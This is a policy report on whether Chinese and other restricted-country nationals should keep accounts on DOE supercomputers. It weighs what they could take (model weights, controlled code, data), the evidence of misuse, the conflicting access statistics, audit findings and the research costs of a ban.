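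The concern would also be weaker if the team trained on public data and planned to release the weights, because anyone could then have the model within a year or so. A computer design is also only a first step. Ranganathan's team had to make and test its proteins, and someone with a harmful aim would need a laboratory to do the same.

The concern is strongest where DOE supplies something besides computing time. Wells lists "diverse genomic datasets" among the department's unique advantages in the genome project. If those data and the model's weights are kept private, an account on the project offers something that a user could not get by renting chips. Reviewers could ask whether the data and weights are public before asking where users were born.

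### Trained models

A project member can normally copy the weights of the model the project is training. Weights are easy to move because they are small compared with the training data. At two bytes per parameter, the figure Vooturi and colleagues use, a 400-billion-parameter model takes up 800 gigabytes. Someone could download it in under two hours over an ordinary connection of one gigabit per second.

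The fusion project's team expects a million simulations to produce some 300 petabytes of data. Downloading that at 100 gigabits a second would take about nine months, and few institutions could store it. The finished model should be a tiny fraction of that size but would capture much of the simulations' value. If DOE monitors only one kind of file leaving its machines, it should monitor model weights.

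Publication may release the weights anyway, depending on the project. Daniel Jacobson's group at Oak Ridge has 750,000 Frontier node-hours to adapt a 400-billion-parameter model from Meta's Llama 4 family to reason about networks of genes and proteins. The group promises that the resulting models and tools will be open for scientific use. HPCwire's *INCITE Program Awards Supercomputing Time to 75 High-Impact Projects* lists an earlier award of 600,000 Frontier node-hours to a University of Maryland team to train new kinds of neural network and make them openly available.

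The award descriptions for two other projects, AuroraGPT and the genome model, do not mention releasing weights, and neither does the Intel paper. A project led by Silvia Crivelli of Berkeley Lab almost certainly can't release its weights freely. Her team has trained two language models entirely on the health records of American veterans. The larger has 13.6 billion parameters, and the team now plans one with 100 billion. A model may memorise some of its training data, so its weights need nearly as much protection as the records.

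Training software also saves a model's weights at regular intervals so that a failed run can restart, and each saved version is a working model. Vooturi's team, for instance, kept copies from throughout the run in case training went wrong later. Testing a model before release therefore gives little protection unless the weights stay at the centre from the start of training. Keeping them there would inconvenience collaborators who want to experiment on their own machines.

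### Controlled software

Ordinary users of an open-science project mostly run programs that anyone can get. Several of the 2026 teams use or maintain open-source codes, such as QMCPACK for the quantum physics of materials and AutoMech for chemical reactions. A Chinese postdoc who copied QMCPACK from Frontier would get the same code she could download at home.

A user account can also transfer export-controlled programs, which published papers almost never include. A paper on turbine cooling gives equations and results, perhaps enough for an expert to write a similar program after years of work, but not the tested source code. The eventual publication of results is therefore a poor reason to dismiss concerns about this type of transfer.

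Access is also much narrower, because a user must belong to the project that brought the software to the machine and may need an export licence to see the source code. The compiled version is the weak point, because members need it to run jobs, and on most systems anyone who can run a program can also copy it unless the owner has set the file to allow running only. The copy would be hard to modify but could still do calculations elsewhere.

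Foreign users also bring in software. Richard Sandberg's group at the University of Melbourne has a million Frontier node-hours to study turbine cooling with its own program, HiPSTAR, in partnership with General Electric Aerospace.

### Other users' data

A user can reach files that another team has not shared only through a mistake by the owner, a flaw in the system or a deliberate attack. An attacker with an account starts with an advantage over one without.

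The data on the disks varies widely in value. Some teams will publish nearly everything, so an intruder who copied their files would mostly get the data sooner. Rodrigo Freitas of MIT plans to calculate more than 2,500 phase diagrams for metal alloys (charts of the structure an alloy takes at each temperature and composition) and make all the data public. A Berkeley group will put its earthquake simulations in an open database.

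Even some research with a clear military use is headed for publication. Carlo Scalo of Purdue University has 315,000 node-hours on Aurora to simulate shock waves over the control surfaces of hypersonic vehicles, starting with a simple ramp and moving on to the High-Speed Army Reference Vehicle. He intends to share the data through a public server. For anyone who thinks China should not have these data, that server is a bigger concern than who has an account on Aurora. The 1985 directive's argument that the government had its chance to classify the work is most persuasive in cases like this.

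Companies, by contrast, have no reason to publish their data. GE Aerospace, Boeing and NASA are simulating a new type of aircraft engine on both machines. Published papers might reveal the main findings but probably not the exact geometry of the engine and wing. The veterans' health records should never become public.

The people best placed to copy a company's data are the members of its own project. Sandberg's team in Melbourne works with surface scans of used turbine parts. Members who need those scans for their simulations can read them, so the company must either trust the team or give it a less revealing version. A ban by nationality would remove some of those members, but the company can already choose whom to work with.

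### Experience of running large jobs

Running a program on thousands of nodes involves problems that don't arise on ten nodes. Chips fail in the middle of a job, and communication between nodes can take longer than the calculations.

Much of this knowledge is public. Dash and colleagues published the settings that worked on Frontier and the measurements behind them. The Intel team explained how it automatically replaces failed nodes and catches nodes that keep running but return nonsense. Companies publish similar material. *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025) gives detailed measurements from a large training run on newer AMD chips, including how to choose a model's shape to suit them.

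This kind of expertise may be more useful to China than to most countries. Nearly all the standard training software is written for Nvidia chips, so Oak Ridge's researchers had to convert it for AMD's, and they offered the work as a blueprint for other non-Nvidia machines. Chinese laboratories that have to use Huawei's Ascend chips face a similar conversion. They can read the blueprint without an account. The details that depend on AMD's software won't carry over to Huawei's chips.

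Papers leave out the help users get from people. A fusion team led by Xishuo Wei of the University of California, Irvine credits specialists from both computing centres, AMD and Intel with making its program run well on Frontier and Aurora. Someone who has worked through a difficult fault with engineers who know the chip learns how they approach it, and would probably fix the next fault faster, even on a different machine. This advantage is hard to measure, and it goes mainly to the few people who tune a project's code. Most users submit jobs that a colleague has already got working, and they learn much less.

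## Whether access has caused harm and whether vetting catches it

None of the cases below involves a foreign national who demonstrably misused an account at one of the three computing centres, though court files or a laboratory's own records may contain such a case. The best-known losses from DOE's laboratories involve employees and professors. A user could take home unfinished models, licensed code or valuable experience from Frontier, but that possibility doesn't show that anyone has used an account to harm the United States.

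### How many people have access

Critics of DOE often begin with the number of Chinese nationals at its laboratories. Several such numbers are in use, and they measure different things. Kredo quotes a total for fiscal 2023 from the Senate Intelligence Committee and a three-year total from the office of Senator Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican. The January 2026 letter to Wright gives a count of approvals, which The Washington Times (2026) dates only to "recent years" and MeriTalk dates to fiscal 2024. Lee and Cotton's June letter gives four numbers for fiscal 2025, which ended that September. *Containment Breach*, a December 2025 report by the House Select Committee on the CCP that criticizes DOE's research security, gives another.

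| Period | Number | Who | Unit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FY2023 | About 40,000 | All foreign citizens | People granted access to premises, information or technology | Senate Intelligence Committee, in Kredo |
| FY2023 | Over 8,000 | Chinese and Russian citizens | Same | Same |
| Sept 2021 to Aug 2024 | 28,028 | Chinese nationals | People or trips (unclear) | Ernst's office, in Kredo |
| Same | 1,608 and 304 | Russians and Iranians | People or trips (unclear) | Same |
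| FY2024 | About 3,200 | Chinese nationals without green cards | People approved | January letter, in MeriTalk |
| FY2025 | About 1,900 | Chinese nationals | Short visits (events) | Senator Mike Lee's office |
| FY2025 | About 1,300 | Chinese nationals | Long research assignments (roughly people) | Same |
| FY2025 | About 2,100 | Chinese nationals | Employees (people) | Same |
| FY2025 | Over 5,000 | Chinese nationals | Uses of user facilities, in person or remote (events) | Same |
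| 2025 | Nearly 2,000 | Chinese nationals | Researchers and contractors (people) | House Select Committee on the CCP |

These figures can't show a trend because they count different groups. The 2024 figure is less than half the 2023 figure, but the 2023 figure includes Russians as well as Chinese nationals, and the 2024 figure leaves out green-card holders. The 2024 figure may also leave out people whose earlier approval was still valid, since an approval can last two years.

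Ernst's total is the hardest to interpret. Kredo's article describes it first as nearly 30,000 trips and then as nearly 30,000 people. The total averages about 9,900 Chinese and Russian nationals a year, somewhat more than the Senate committee's figure for 2023. A scientist who came back every year is probably counted three times.

The figures for 2025 also can't be added into a meaningful total. The first three sum to 5,300, but that mixes visits with people, and a Chinese postdoc on a long assignment who also ran an experiment at a user facility could appear in two rows.

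Lee and Cotton do not define a "use" of a user facility. It probably means one person's approved use of one facility, so a chemist with accounts at both Berkeley and Argonne would count twice. It is very unlikely to mean a login, because twenty people logging in once every working day would reach 5,000 in a year.

User facilities also include X-ray and neutron sources. Many users examine samples of batteries, alloys or proteins at X-ray sources such as the Advanced Photon Source at Argonne and the National Synchrotron Light Source II at Brookhaven. The figures in the table don't separate out the three computing centres, so they don't show how many Chinese nationals have accounts on Frontier, Aurora or Perlmutter. DOE should be able to work that out from its tracking database.

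At the February 2025 hearing of the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee, Cotton used the 2023 figures to claim that one in five foreign scientists in the laboratories was Chinese or Russian. The proportion is right, but the count includes people who received only information or technology, some of whom may never have entered a laboratory.

### Documented harm

The largest group of cases comes from Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory in New Mexico. A private intelligence report cited by MeriTalk identified 162 Chinese nationals who worked there and then returned to Chinese universities and research institutions between 1987 and 2021. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, 59 of them joined China's Thousand Talents recruitment programme or its youth branch. Some of the scientists who returned worked on hypersonic weapons and quieter submarines.

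This is good evidence that experience at an American laboratory can help a foreign military, even when nobody steals files. But Los Alamos is now closed to Chinese citizens. Its former staff had also worked beside American colleagues, so they learned much more than a student who submits jobs to Perlmutter from another country. The group grew by fewer than five people a year, and many of them went into civilian research.

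Dabbar, the former under secretary, described other cases to the senators. He said Chinese employees of DOE laboratories had stolen inventions and taken them to China to commercialise, had formed "spy cells" and had tried to recruit senior laboratory staff. He also said his team had found people at one laboratory doing joint nuclear weapons work with China. He didn't name the laboratories or the people in his oral testimony, so his claims are hard to check, though he had been in a position to know.

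Some of what Dabbar found had been legal. When he took office, DOE let laboratory researchers also hold jobs in China. According to Ison, the department began prohibiting participation in foreign talent programmes in 2019. Better screening would not have prevented conduct that DOE's rules allowed, so those cases are stronger evidence of bad rules than of bad vetting.

*Containment Breach* has the most material. House investigators searched publication databases, grant records and Chinese-language sources for the two years to June 2025 and found about 4,350 papers that acknowledged DOE funding or support and involved Chinese institutions. Roughly half involved what the House Select Committee on the CCP calls China's defence research and industrial base. That category includes the military's own university and any university that China's defence-science agency helps to administer, among them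 Peking and Tsinghua. Because it is based on institution and not research subject, it includes a Peking University astronomer who studies distant galaxies.

A joint paper is evidence of contact, but the harm depends on what the partners exchanged. The committee's best evidence of harm is a document it attributes to the Chinese Academy of Engineering. The document credits a professor in the United States, who had worked on DOE-funded research, with helping China develop materials for advanced weapons during a twelve-year partnership. A Chinese institution has reasons to exaggerate the value of its partnerships, but this is still much stronger evidence than a joint paper. The committee does not attribute the professor's contribution, which was expertise in materials, to a supercomputer account, and a ban on Chinese nationals would not have covered an American professor.

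### Papers that mention the computing centres

Two of the House committee's case studies involve NERSC. One is a 2025 paper on alloys by researchers from Ames National Laboratory in Iowa, Iowa State University and two institutions in Wuhan, one of which has a department of military optoelectronics. Ames had a grant of NERSC computer time for its share of the work. The other is a 2024 paper by researchers from Oak Ridge National Laboratory and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Mechanics, which runs a wind tunnel for hypersonic research. The researchers used NERSC and CADES, a smaller computing system at Oak Ridge.

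Neither case shows that a Chinese author had an account. Scientists normally thank the centre whose machine they used, but they don't usually say who logged in. A researcher in Iowa could have run every calculation and emailed the results to Wuhan. If so, the Chinese coauthors received findings and perhaps some unpublished data, and closing NERSC to Chinese users would not have prevented that.

The House Select Committee on the CCP concluded that DOE had let people linked to China's defence sector use its advanced computers, "directly or indirectly". The committee warned in its list of findings that China "may" exploit these resources, but later in the report it stated that China is exploiting them. The two NERSC papers support the claim that China may exploit them, but the claim that it is doing so needs evidence of what someone did with the machine.

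A third case is more worrying, though it also doesn't involve a supercomputer account. In 2025, researchers at China's main nuclear weapons complex published a study of high-altitude nuclear explosions. They acknowledged software from the Flash Center, a research group at the universities of Chicago and Rochester that DOE and NNSA have supported. The paper appears to have no American coauthors. American scientific software clearly served a foreign weapons laboratory in this case. The remedy would be tighter control over who can get the code, because removing Chinese users from Frontier would not stop the laboratory from getting it.

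China's embassy rejected the whole report, telling Klepper and Tang of the Associated Press that the committee had "no credibility" and that American politicians were obstructing normal scientific exchange.

### DOE-funded work on Chinese supercomputers

In March 2025 Lee wrote to the directors of Oak Ridge, Los Alamos and Argonne about researchers with American funding who had been using supercomputers in China. He was following up an investigation by a conservative news organisation. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Mike Lee Wants To Know Why US Nuclear Research Projects Are Tapping...*, the investigation found 102 projects with Defense Department or DOE funding that used at least one of five sanctioned Chinese centres. The research dated from 2016 to 2024.

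The Commerce Department put China's national supercomputing centres on its Entity List in 2015. It believed that Tianhe-1A in Tianjin and Tianhe-2 in Guangzhou had a role in nuclear explosive work. China's military university developed both machines, though industry also uses Tianhe-1A for oil exploration and aircraft design.

ExchangeMonitor's *Senate Energy chair Lee seeks answers on lab researchers using Chinese computers* (2025) lists the four questions that Lee gave the directors until 5 April to answer:

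- Must researchers disclose their use of foreign supercomputers?
- Has the laboratory checked whether any of this work broke export-control or sanctions law?
- What has it done to stop researchers from working with Chinese supercomputing centres?
- Will it make disclosure mandatory?

The practice appeared in papers until at least 2025. The House Select Committee on the CCP found a 2025 paper for which physicists at Michigan State and Peking universities, with DOE support, ran nuclear fission calculations on Tianhe-1A. One of the Peking physicists had been a postdoc at Oak Ridge and the University of Tennessee from 2007 to 2012.

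Running calculations on a supercomputer in Tianjin carries a different risk from giving a foreigner an account on Frontier. DOE decides who may use Frontier, can look at the files there and can close an account. It has none of those powers in Tianjin, where the operators could copy whatever a team uploads. Lee was concerned about that kind of interception. Banning Chinese nationals from the laboratories would not address it, because the people DOE would have to restrain are its own staff and grant recipients. The GATE Act might make the problem slightly worse, since a mixed team that lost its accounts on Perlmutter could move its calculations to a Chinese machine.

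How much harm any of the 102 projects did depends on what the researchers sent. Uploading export-controlled code to a listed centre could break the law. But if a Chinese coauthor ran a published program in China and contributed a graph, the project transferred little American technology. These cases are also weak evidence that Chinese scientists depend on DOE's computers, because the coauthors evidently had large machines of their own.

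### What auditors have examined

DOE's inspector general, the department's internal watchdog, has criticised the handling of foreign researchers for more than twenty years. In a January 2004 report on classified technologies at Los Alamos, Sandia and Oak Ridge, the office found foreign nationals working on secret research programmes that were off limits to them, according to *Labs' Sloppy Security for Classified Tech* (2004). Sandia had also skipped the required classification and counterintelligence reviews for important research agreements.

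Later in that decade, under Energy Secretary Samuel Bodman, the inspector general saw improvement but still found significant lapses. Lobsenz reported in the trade publication Defense Daily that DOE was failing to cut off some workers' access to sensitive data after they no longer needed it. One weapons laboratory let visiting researchers from non-sensitive countries bring in their own laptops. In another review, the inspector general found that foreign visitors to a nuclear weapons site did not always have the required escorts. The conservative group Judicial Watch publicised that review in *Foreign Nationals Get Free Rein at U.S. Nuclear Lab*.

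The lapse in cutting off access is relevant to computing centres, because a centre can make the same mistake when a user leaves a project and nobody tells the staff. The findings about escorts and laptops don't matter for someone who runs simulations remotely from Munich. In every case, a laboratory didn't follow a DOE rule. The centres could fail in the same way, because the steps in the access order only work if people carry them out.

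Two more recent audits by the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General cover related subjects but don't test whether access has caused harm or whether vetting catches it. *The Department of Energy Did Not Consistently Comply With Department Order 486.1A* (2025) concerns the ban on taking part in foreign talent programmes and the limits on other work for foreign governments. It is relevant to whether DOE can discover hidden ties, but the order applies to employees of the department and its laboratories, and most computer users work elsewhere. *Additional Actions Could Improve the Department of Energy's Pilot Vetting Process* (2026) makes two recommendations about a vetting scheme in the Office of International Affairs, which doesn't decide who gets an account.

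The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, criticised DOE in 2023 for not fully implementing its insider threat programme, which is meant to find trusted people who turn against their employer. ClearanceJobs' *National Laboratories the Weakest Link in Government Secrecy* (2023) gives the example of Pedro Leonardo Mascheroni, a former Los Alamos scientist who went to prison in 2015 for trying to sell nuclear secrets to Venezuela. He was a US citizen, so the vetting of foreign nationals would not have covered him. GAO's *Research Security* (2026) covers safeguards against discrimination when agencies screen research grants.

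The public can't read what may be the most relevant review. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, a federally funded research centre interviewed laboratory scientists, surveyed sites and gave DOE an unclassified report on serious security failures, some of them in the department's own intelligence office. The head of that office then classified the report, which the committee believes was meant to bury the findings, and later lost the job. Dabbar mentioned a classified review by MITRE, a nonprofit that runs several such centres, and this may be the same review.

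### What DOE has fixed

The March 2026 access order addresses some of the criticism with a longer questionnaire and stricter timing for indices checks. DOE also updated its risk matrix in 2026, according to Ison. Its new method of assessing individual visitors should make two laboratories less likely to reach opposite conclusions about the same person.

The audits described above all came out before the order, so they cannot show whether these changes work. A useful follow-up would sample computing accounts and check whether each had a completed search, a host who followed the work and an end date that staff enforced.

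### Refusals, delays and staff

Even a full audit of the paperwork would not show whether reviewers make good decisions. Records of refusals could help show this, but the law doesn't require DOE to publish them or its quarterly reports to Congress. Ison gave the House committee no figures on refusals, waiting times or the number of reviewers.

The evidence from former officials is anecdotal. Dabbar recalled an Iranian citizen whom DOE decided not to hire because of the technology involved. Richmond, who held a similar post under President Biden, told the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee that disputes between a laboratory and its counterintelligence staff would come to her, and that she had seen no worrying ones. She may have seen none because the decisions were easy, because the staff had stopped objecting, or because laboratories withdrew difficult requests before anyone ruled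 on them.

A refusal rate would have the same problem. A laboratory that refuses one applicant in a hundred might have careless reviewers, or it might have mostly harmless applicants. To judge the reviewers, DOE would need to know how many of the people they approved later caused trouble and how many of those they refused would have been harmless. DOE can investigate the people it admitted, but it can rarely learn what the refused applicants would have done.

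Cotton also said at the hearing that he believed someone refused by one laboratory could apply to another, and Dabbar wasn't sure whether that was still so. Letting each laboratory decide for itself is reasonable if the first one objected to the subject of the research, but not if it had evidence of spying. A position at one agency can also help someone get into another. Dabbar described a Chinese national who used a job at a DOE laboratory to join an important quantum project at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency, before DOE realised there was a problem and warned Commerce.

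The best figures on delays are the laboratories' own planning times of 45 to 60 days for people from restricted countries, but these don't measure how carefully anyone reviews the applications. The House Select Committee on the CCP reported that the office that screens DOE's grants had two contract analysts for Chinese-language sources during the two years it studied. Each analyst would have had to check more than four papers every working day to keep up with the 4,350 joint papers from that period. This is a serious shortage because many Chinese institutions describe their military work only in Chinese. The committee's figure doesn't cover the counterintelligence officers who review requests for laboratory access.

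### What a lack of known cases can show

Defenders of open access could argue that if Chinese users were abusing their accounts, someone would have caught one by now. How good an argument that is depends on how likely anyone is to notice. Suppose there have been *n* incidents of misuse, and each has the same independent chance *d* that someone detects it and makes it public. The chance that the public knows of none is then:

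(1 − *d*)^*n*

| Incidents | If 1% become public | If 5% become public | If 20% become public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 77% | 33% |
| 50 | 61% | 8% | Almost zero |

These inputs are invented, but they show that how much can be inferred from an empty record depends on how often incidents come to light. An empty record would almost rule out fifty incidents if one in five came to light, but if only one in a hundred did, the record would more likely than not be empty even after fifty. Five careful thieves could easily escape notice at any of the lower rates.

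The detection rate is probably low, because much of what a user might pass on is material that she may legitimately download, such as the weights of her own team's model. The computing centre would see an ordinary file transfer and would not know if she discussed the work with someone in Shanghai a year later. If oversight of remote users is as limited as Lee and Cotton say, their case for more monitoring is stronger, but neither they nor DOE can tell how much misuse there has been.

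Officials may also keep what they find secret. A laboratory can close an account without prosecuting anyone, and counterintelligence officers may prefer to watch a suspect. Heinrich told the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee that senators had always discussed the laboratories' security in classified sessions. MeriTalk mentions several FBI investigations of espionage with links to China and the laboratories. The existence of an investigation doesn't establish that espionage occurred, and the article doesn't connect any of them to a computing account.

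On the other hand, House investigators received briefings from DOE and read thousands of papers looking for problems. A Chinese user caught stealing another team's data from Frontier would have made a much stronger case study than the acknowledgements in papers that they relied on. Their reliance on acknowledgements is some evidence against frequent, clumsy misuse, but hardly any against misuse by a few patient people or future pressure from Beijing.

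Access counts also fail as a measure of risk because the number of users is only one factor in the expected harm from a group. The others are how likely each user is to misuse the access and how much damage each could do beyond what would happen anyway. A thousand Chinese users who work with public climate data may pose less risk than three people of any nationality who can read an unpublished turbine design, but counting users, as the senators do, makes the first group look more than 300 times as dangerous.

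Known cases can mislead in the same way. When DOE banned talent programmes, contracts that had been legal became violations, so the number of recorded violations could rise without any change in behaviour. Better monitoring at the computing centres would have the same effect. If DOE started monitoring downloads of model weights and found six suspicious transfers in a year, the count would rise from zero to six even if such transfers had been happening all along.

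DOE could directly estimate how often the centres detect misuse. With the centres' agreement, a few trusted staff could pose as ordinary users, copy decoy files or run a disguised job, and see whether anyone noticed. The absence of known cases would be fairly reassuring about that kind of misuse if the centres caught sixteen of twenty attempts, but would mean very little if they caught only one.

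## What excluding researchers would cost

Barring Chinese nationals from the computing centres might be worthwhile even without proof of misuse, if the United States lost little by it. How much it would lose depends on who would be barred and whether other people could do their work.

### Who would lose an account

NERSC has far more users than the other two centres, with about 11,600 in 46 countries in 2024, according to its *By the Numbers 2024*. Oak Ridge had 2,072 users that year, according to Abraham and colleagues, and ALCF had 2,103 in fiscal 2025. Some people have accounts at more than one centre.

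None of these totals is broken down by nationality. DOE Office of Science's *By Institution* maps the number of users from each institution at each facility in fiscal 2025, and readers can filter the map by country. The office's *Data Archive* has similar data back to fiscal 2013. But a user's institution is a poor guide to citizenship, since a Chinese doctoral student at Ohio State, for example, counts as a user from Ohio.

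The same problem affects the one DOE facility with a published foreign share, EMSL, a molecular-science laboratory in Washington State. Its *User and Proposal Statistics* (2026) lists 44 of 599 users, or 7 percent, as foreign in fiscal 2025. But "foreign" is one of six categories, alongside "academic" and "industry", that add up to 599, so each user is counted only once. "Foreign" must therefore mean people who work abroad, and the Chinese students at American universities are presumably counted as "academic".

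By a rough estimate, about 500 of the graduate students who use NERSC are Chinese nationals. Graduate students make up 32 percent of NERSC's users, or about 3,700 people. *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) reports that about a third of the visa holders in American science and engineering doctoral programmes come from China. The estimate assumes that 40 percent of NERSC's graduate students hold visas. Postdocs, who are another 19 percent of users, would add to the total.

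Few of the people a ban would remove are likely to lead large projects from abroad. At least three of the 75 INCITE projects for 2026 are led from abroad, by Jean-Philip Piquemal at the Sorbonne, Peter Coveney at University College London, and Richard Sandberg in Melbourne. Of the first 22 projects in the programme's alphabetical list, six have a leader or co-investigator at a foreign institution, all of them in Europe. A ban would therefore mostly remove students, postdocs and laboratory employees from projects led by American institutions.

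The number of employees at risk is also uncertain, because Senator Mike Lee's figure of about 2,100 Chinese employees covers all of DOE's laboratories.

### What happened after earlier restrictions

The closest evidence on the effects of a ban comes from studies of American science since relations with China worsened. In a paper revised in May 2025, Flynn and colleagues compared people with Chinese names to everyone else before and after 2016. They used the online CVs of 129,223 people who started doctorates between 2008 and 2019, and the publication records of 273,316 researchers based in the United States.

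One study found that after 2016, ethnically Chinese students became 15 percent less likely to choose an American doctoral programme, a fall of 3.5 percentage points. The fall was 5.7 points among students from the highest-ranked tenth of universities. Most of those who stayed away seem to have gone to other English-speaking countries, since the study found no increase in doctoral students choosing China.

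Flynn and colleagues estimate that 5,760 Chinese students who would have come between 2016 and 2019 did not. That figure is rough, since applying the 15 percent fall directly to the yearly intake they assume would give about 4,000. Universities may also have admitted other people instead, so American programmes did not necessarily have 5,760 fewer students.

Ethnically Chinese researchers already in the United States became 8 to 11 percent less productive, judged by their publications, and 10 percent more likely to stop publishing. Among researchers in China who had relied on American science, output fell little or not at all. The Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours restraint in foreign policy, holds that restrictions may weaken American talent more than China's, and these findings support that view.

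Formal rules do not explain most of these effects. The decline began before the China Initiative, the Justice Department's 2018–2022 campaign against economic espionage. It also affected ethnically Chinese scientists from third countries and people who were probably Chinese Americans. Flynn and colleagues attribute the decline to perceived hostility. An older survey of more than 1,300 academics of Chinese heritage, reported in Physics World's *Survey finds a third of Chinese scientists in the US feel unwelcome*, is consistent with this explanation.

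If they are right, a ban could drive away people whom the GATE Act exempts, such as green-card holders. Supporters could fairly reply that a clear citizenship rule might frighten people less than open-ended investigations did. The data end in 2019, and a new ban can't deter students who have already decided not to come. The effect probably runs in the same direction for supercomputer users, but its size may differ.

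Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science*, studied US-based scientists of any ancestry who had written at least three papers with Chinese colleagues between 2009 and 2013. They matched 6,926 of these scientists with 13,685 similar ones whose foreign coauthors all came from other countries. After 2019, the scientists with Chinese coauthors received 17.5 percent less federal funding a year. By the end of 2021, 92 percent of them were still publishing, compared with 95 percent of the other group.

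Many of these scientists switched topics, which protected their funding in less sensitive fields but not in particle physics, nanotechnology or digital hardware. These sensitive fields overlap considerably with the work done at the computing centres. High-energy physics alone used 20 percent of NERSC's computing in 2024. However, the study measured grants, and a professor whose Chinese student loses a Perlmutter account would keep the grant. Some of the fall in grants may also have occurred because scientists stopped applying.

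An older study applies less directly. *The Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science*, by Jia, Roberts and colleagues, examined more than 113,000 scientists around the time of investigations by the National Institutes of Health. Those with earlier collaborators in China became less productive than those with collaborators elsewhere. But most of the scientists studied were life scientists, and the investigations threatened careers, whereas the GATE Act would close accounts. The study's interviews are more relevant. Scientists described losing research talent and access to laboratories and equipment, according to *What Is the Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science?* from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions.

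*Recent insights into the impact of geopolitical tensions* (2024) covers 1,078 computer science professors of Chinese descent at American universities, about half of whom started after 2018. The count can't show whether geopolitical tensions did any damage, because it includes only professors who were still in their jobs. Their cumulative number by starting date rises by around 10 percent a year from 2000, but a total built this way can't fall, however many professors left.

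### Expertise in the laboratories

Most Chinese scientists who train in the United States have stayed there. Flynn and colleagues cite National Science Foundation data in which 83 percent of Chinese students who finished science and engineering doctorates in 2012 stayed. After 2016, the chance that an ethnically Chinese graduate's first job was in the United States fell by a modest 3.6 percentage points relative to other graduates.

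The GATE Act would exclude these people when they would usually learn to run large simulations, as doctoral students or postdocs who don't yet have green cards. A Chinese physicist who couldn't use Perlmutter during those years might choose a different subject or a different country. If she stayed and became a citizen, Argonne could hire her at 35, but she would lack the experience that would have made her useful.

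The bill has no exception for laboratory employees, and losing them would affect American users too. Oak Ridge's users sent in 3,562 requests for help in 2024, and Abraham and colleagues report that staff resolved 97 percent within three working days. Users would wait longer if the centre lost specialists who know the machine. How much longer depends on how many support staff are Chinese nationals.

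Some of this talent is leaving anyway. Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026) reported that more than a dozen prominent Chinese scientists had left American posts for jobs in China. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found, from limited data, that a larger share of talented Chinese AI researchers than before seem never to leave China. Flynn and colleagues found no such shift among doctoral students in general up to 2019, so AI may be different, or the pattern may have changed since.

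The stay rates suggest that people who go home have been a minority. A supporter of the ban could still cite their departures as evidence that the United States is training its competitors, and that argument has some merit in their case.

### Joint projects and shared data

A large collaboration can usually continue its work after losing one member. For example, a particle-physics project led by Andreas Kronfeld of Fermilab has 3 million node-hours across Aurora and Frontier, and INCITE lists fifteen co-investigators. If one of the project's postdocs lost their account, someone else could probably run the calculations after a delay.

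Small groups are less able to absorb the loss of a researcher. Five of the first 22 INCITE projects name no co-investigator, so the leader presumably depends on a few students and postdocs. In a group of that size, one person often maintains the code. Removing that person mid-award could waste node-hours, because the bill has no transition period and groups normally have to use an award within the year.

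Sharing results without giving researchers access to the supercomputer works only for small files. NERSC stores 460 petabytes of data, and scientists often analyse large datasets on the machine that holds them because moving them would take months. A team at Harvard plans to simulate the universe with 35 trillion particles on Aurora, for astronomers to compare with new surveys of galaxies. A Chinese cosmologist without an account could read the papers and download any extracts the team released, but she would need a colleague to run the analysis if she wanted to test a new idea on the full simulation.

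That arrangement would take up the colleague's time. It would also weaken the security case for the ban, since the cosmologist would still get the output she asked for.

### Access to other countries' machines

American researchers also use foreign supercomputers. In 2024 an Argonne-led team trained an AI model to design proteins using Alps in Switzerland and Leonardo in Italy as well as Frontier and Aurora. Both of that year's Gordon Bell prizes, the main awards in supercomputing, went to projects that ran on Frontier but were led from abroad, one by Giuseppe Barca's group in Melbourne and the other by the KAUST team in Saudi Arabia.

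Neither Australia nor Saudi Arabia is on the GATE Act's list, so these prizes show the value of foreign users in general, not of Chinese users specifically. The bill would also affect teams from allied countries if they have members from listed ones. A German university with an Iranian doctoral student on its Frontier project would have to leave him out, and some universities might take their projects elsewhere instead. It is uncertain whether European governments would restrict Americans in return.

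Europe's access rules are already stricter than America's. EuroHPC, the European Union's joint supercomputing programme, helped pay for Leonardo, LUMI in Finland and JUPITER in Germany. It generally gives time to people who live or work in the EU or in a country associated with the EU's research or digital programmes, and individual calls can be stricter. Host countries distribute their own share of the time separately. An American team usually needs a European partner, while a European team can apply to INCITE directly. Cotton's complaint about unequal access therefore also applies to allies, though to a lesser degree.

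Less is publicly known about the terms on which China's national centres admit foreigners. American-funded researchers have used those machines, in many cases probably through Chinese coauthors. Supporters of a ban would not mind losing that route, since Lee already wants it closed.

### Where excluded users could go

An excluded researcher's options depend mainly on where she works.

| Researcher | Main alternatives | Main difficulty |
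|---|---|---|
| Chinese doctoral student in Ohio | Academic supercomputers through ACCESS; commercial cloud | Smaller awards, or high prices |
| Iranian doctoral student in Germany | EuroHPC and German machines | Competition, sanctions and export rules |
| Professor in Beijing | Chinese supercomputers | Converting code to different chips |

Replacing a full award would be expensive for the Ohio student's group. For AI training, a million Frontier node-hours are equivalent to about 1.5 million hours on an H100 chip, which would cost about $3.8 million at an assumed $2.50 an hour.

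The professor in Beijing would probably lose the least, because China has very large supercomputers of its own and its scientists depend less on foreign partners than they used to. According to *The Securitization of Science* (2026), papers by authors based only in China received 15 percent fewer citations than the world average in 2018, after adjusting for field, but had reached the average by about 2025. Chinese papers with foreign coauthors received 72 to 86 percent more citations than average between 2018 and 2022. Some of that gap must exist because stronger scientists attract foreign partners.

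AAU's *Scientific Talent in America* reports that the European Commission has announced $565 million to attract researchers and that China launched a "K visa" for foreign science and technology graduates in October 2025. Losing a Frontier account doesn't force anyone to leave the United States, but these offers make leaving easier.

### Could others take their place?

Supporters of a ban can reply that American and allied researchers would gladly take the places. Demand for time on the machines is certainly high, and rising:

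| INCITE round | Proposals | Node-hours requested | Projects awarded | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, from HPCwire | 108 | 103.5 million | 75 | 69% |
| 2026, from OLCF | 143 | 141 million | 75 | 52% |

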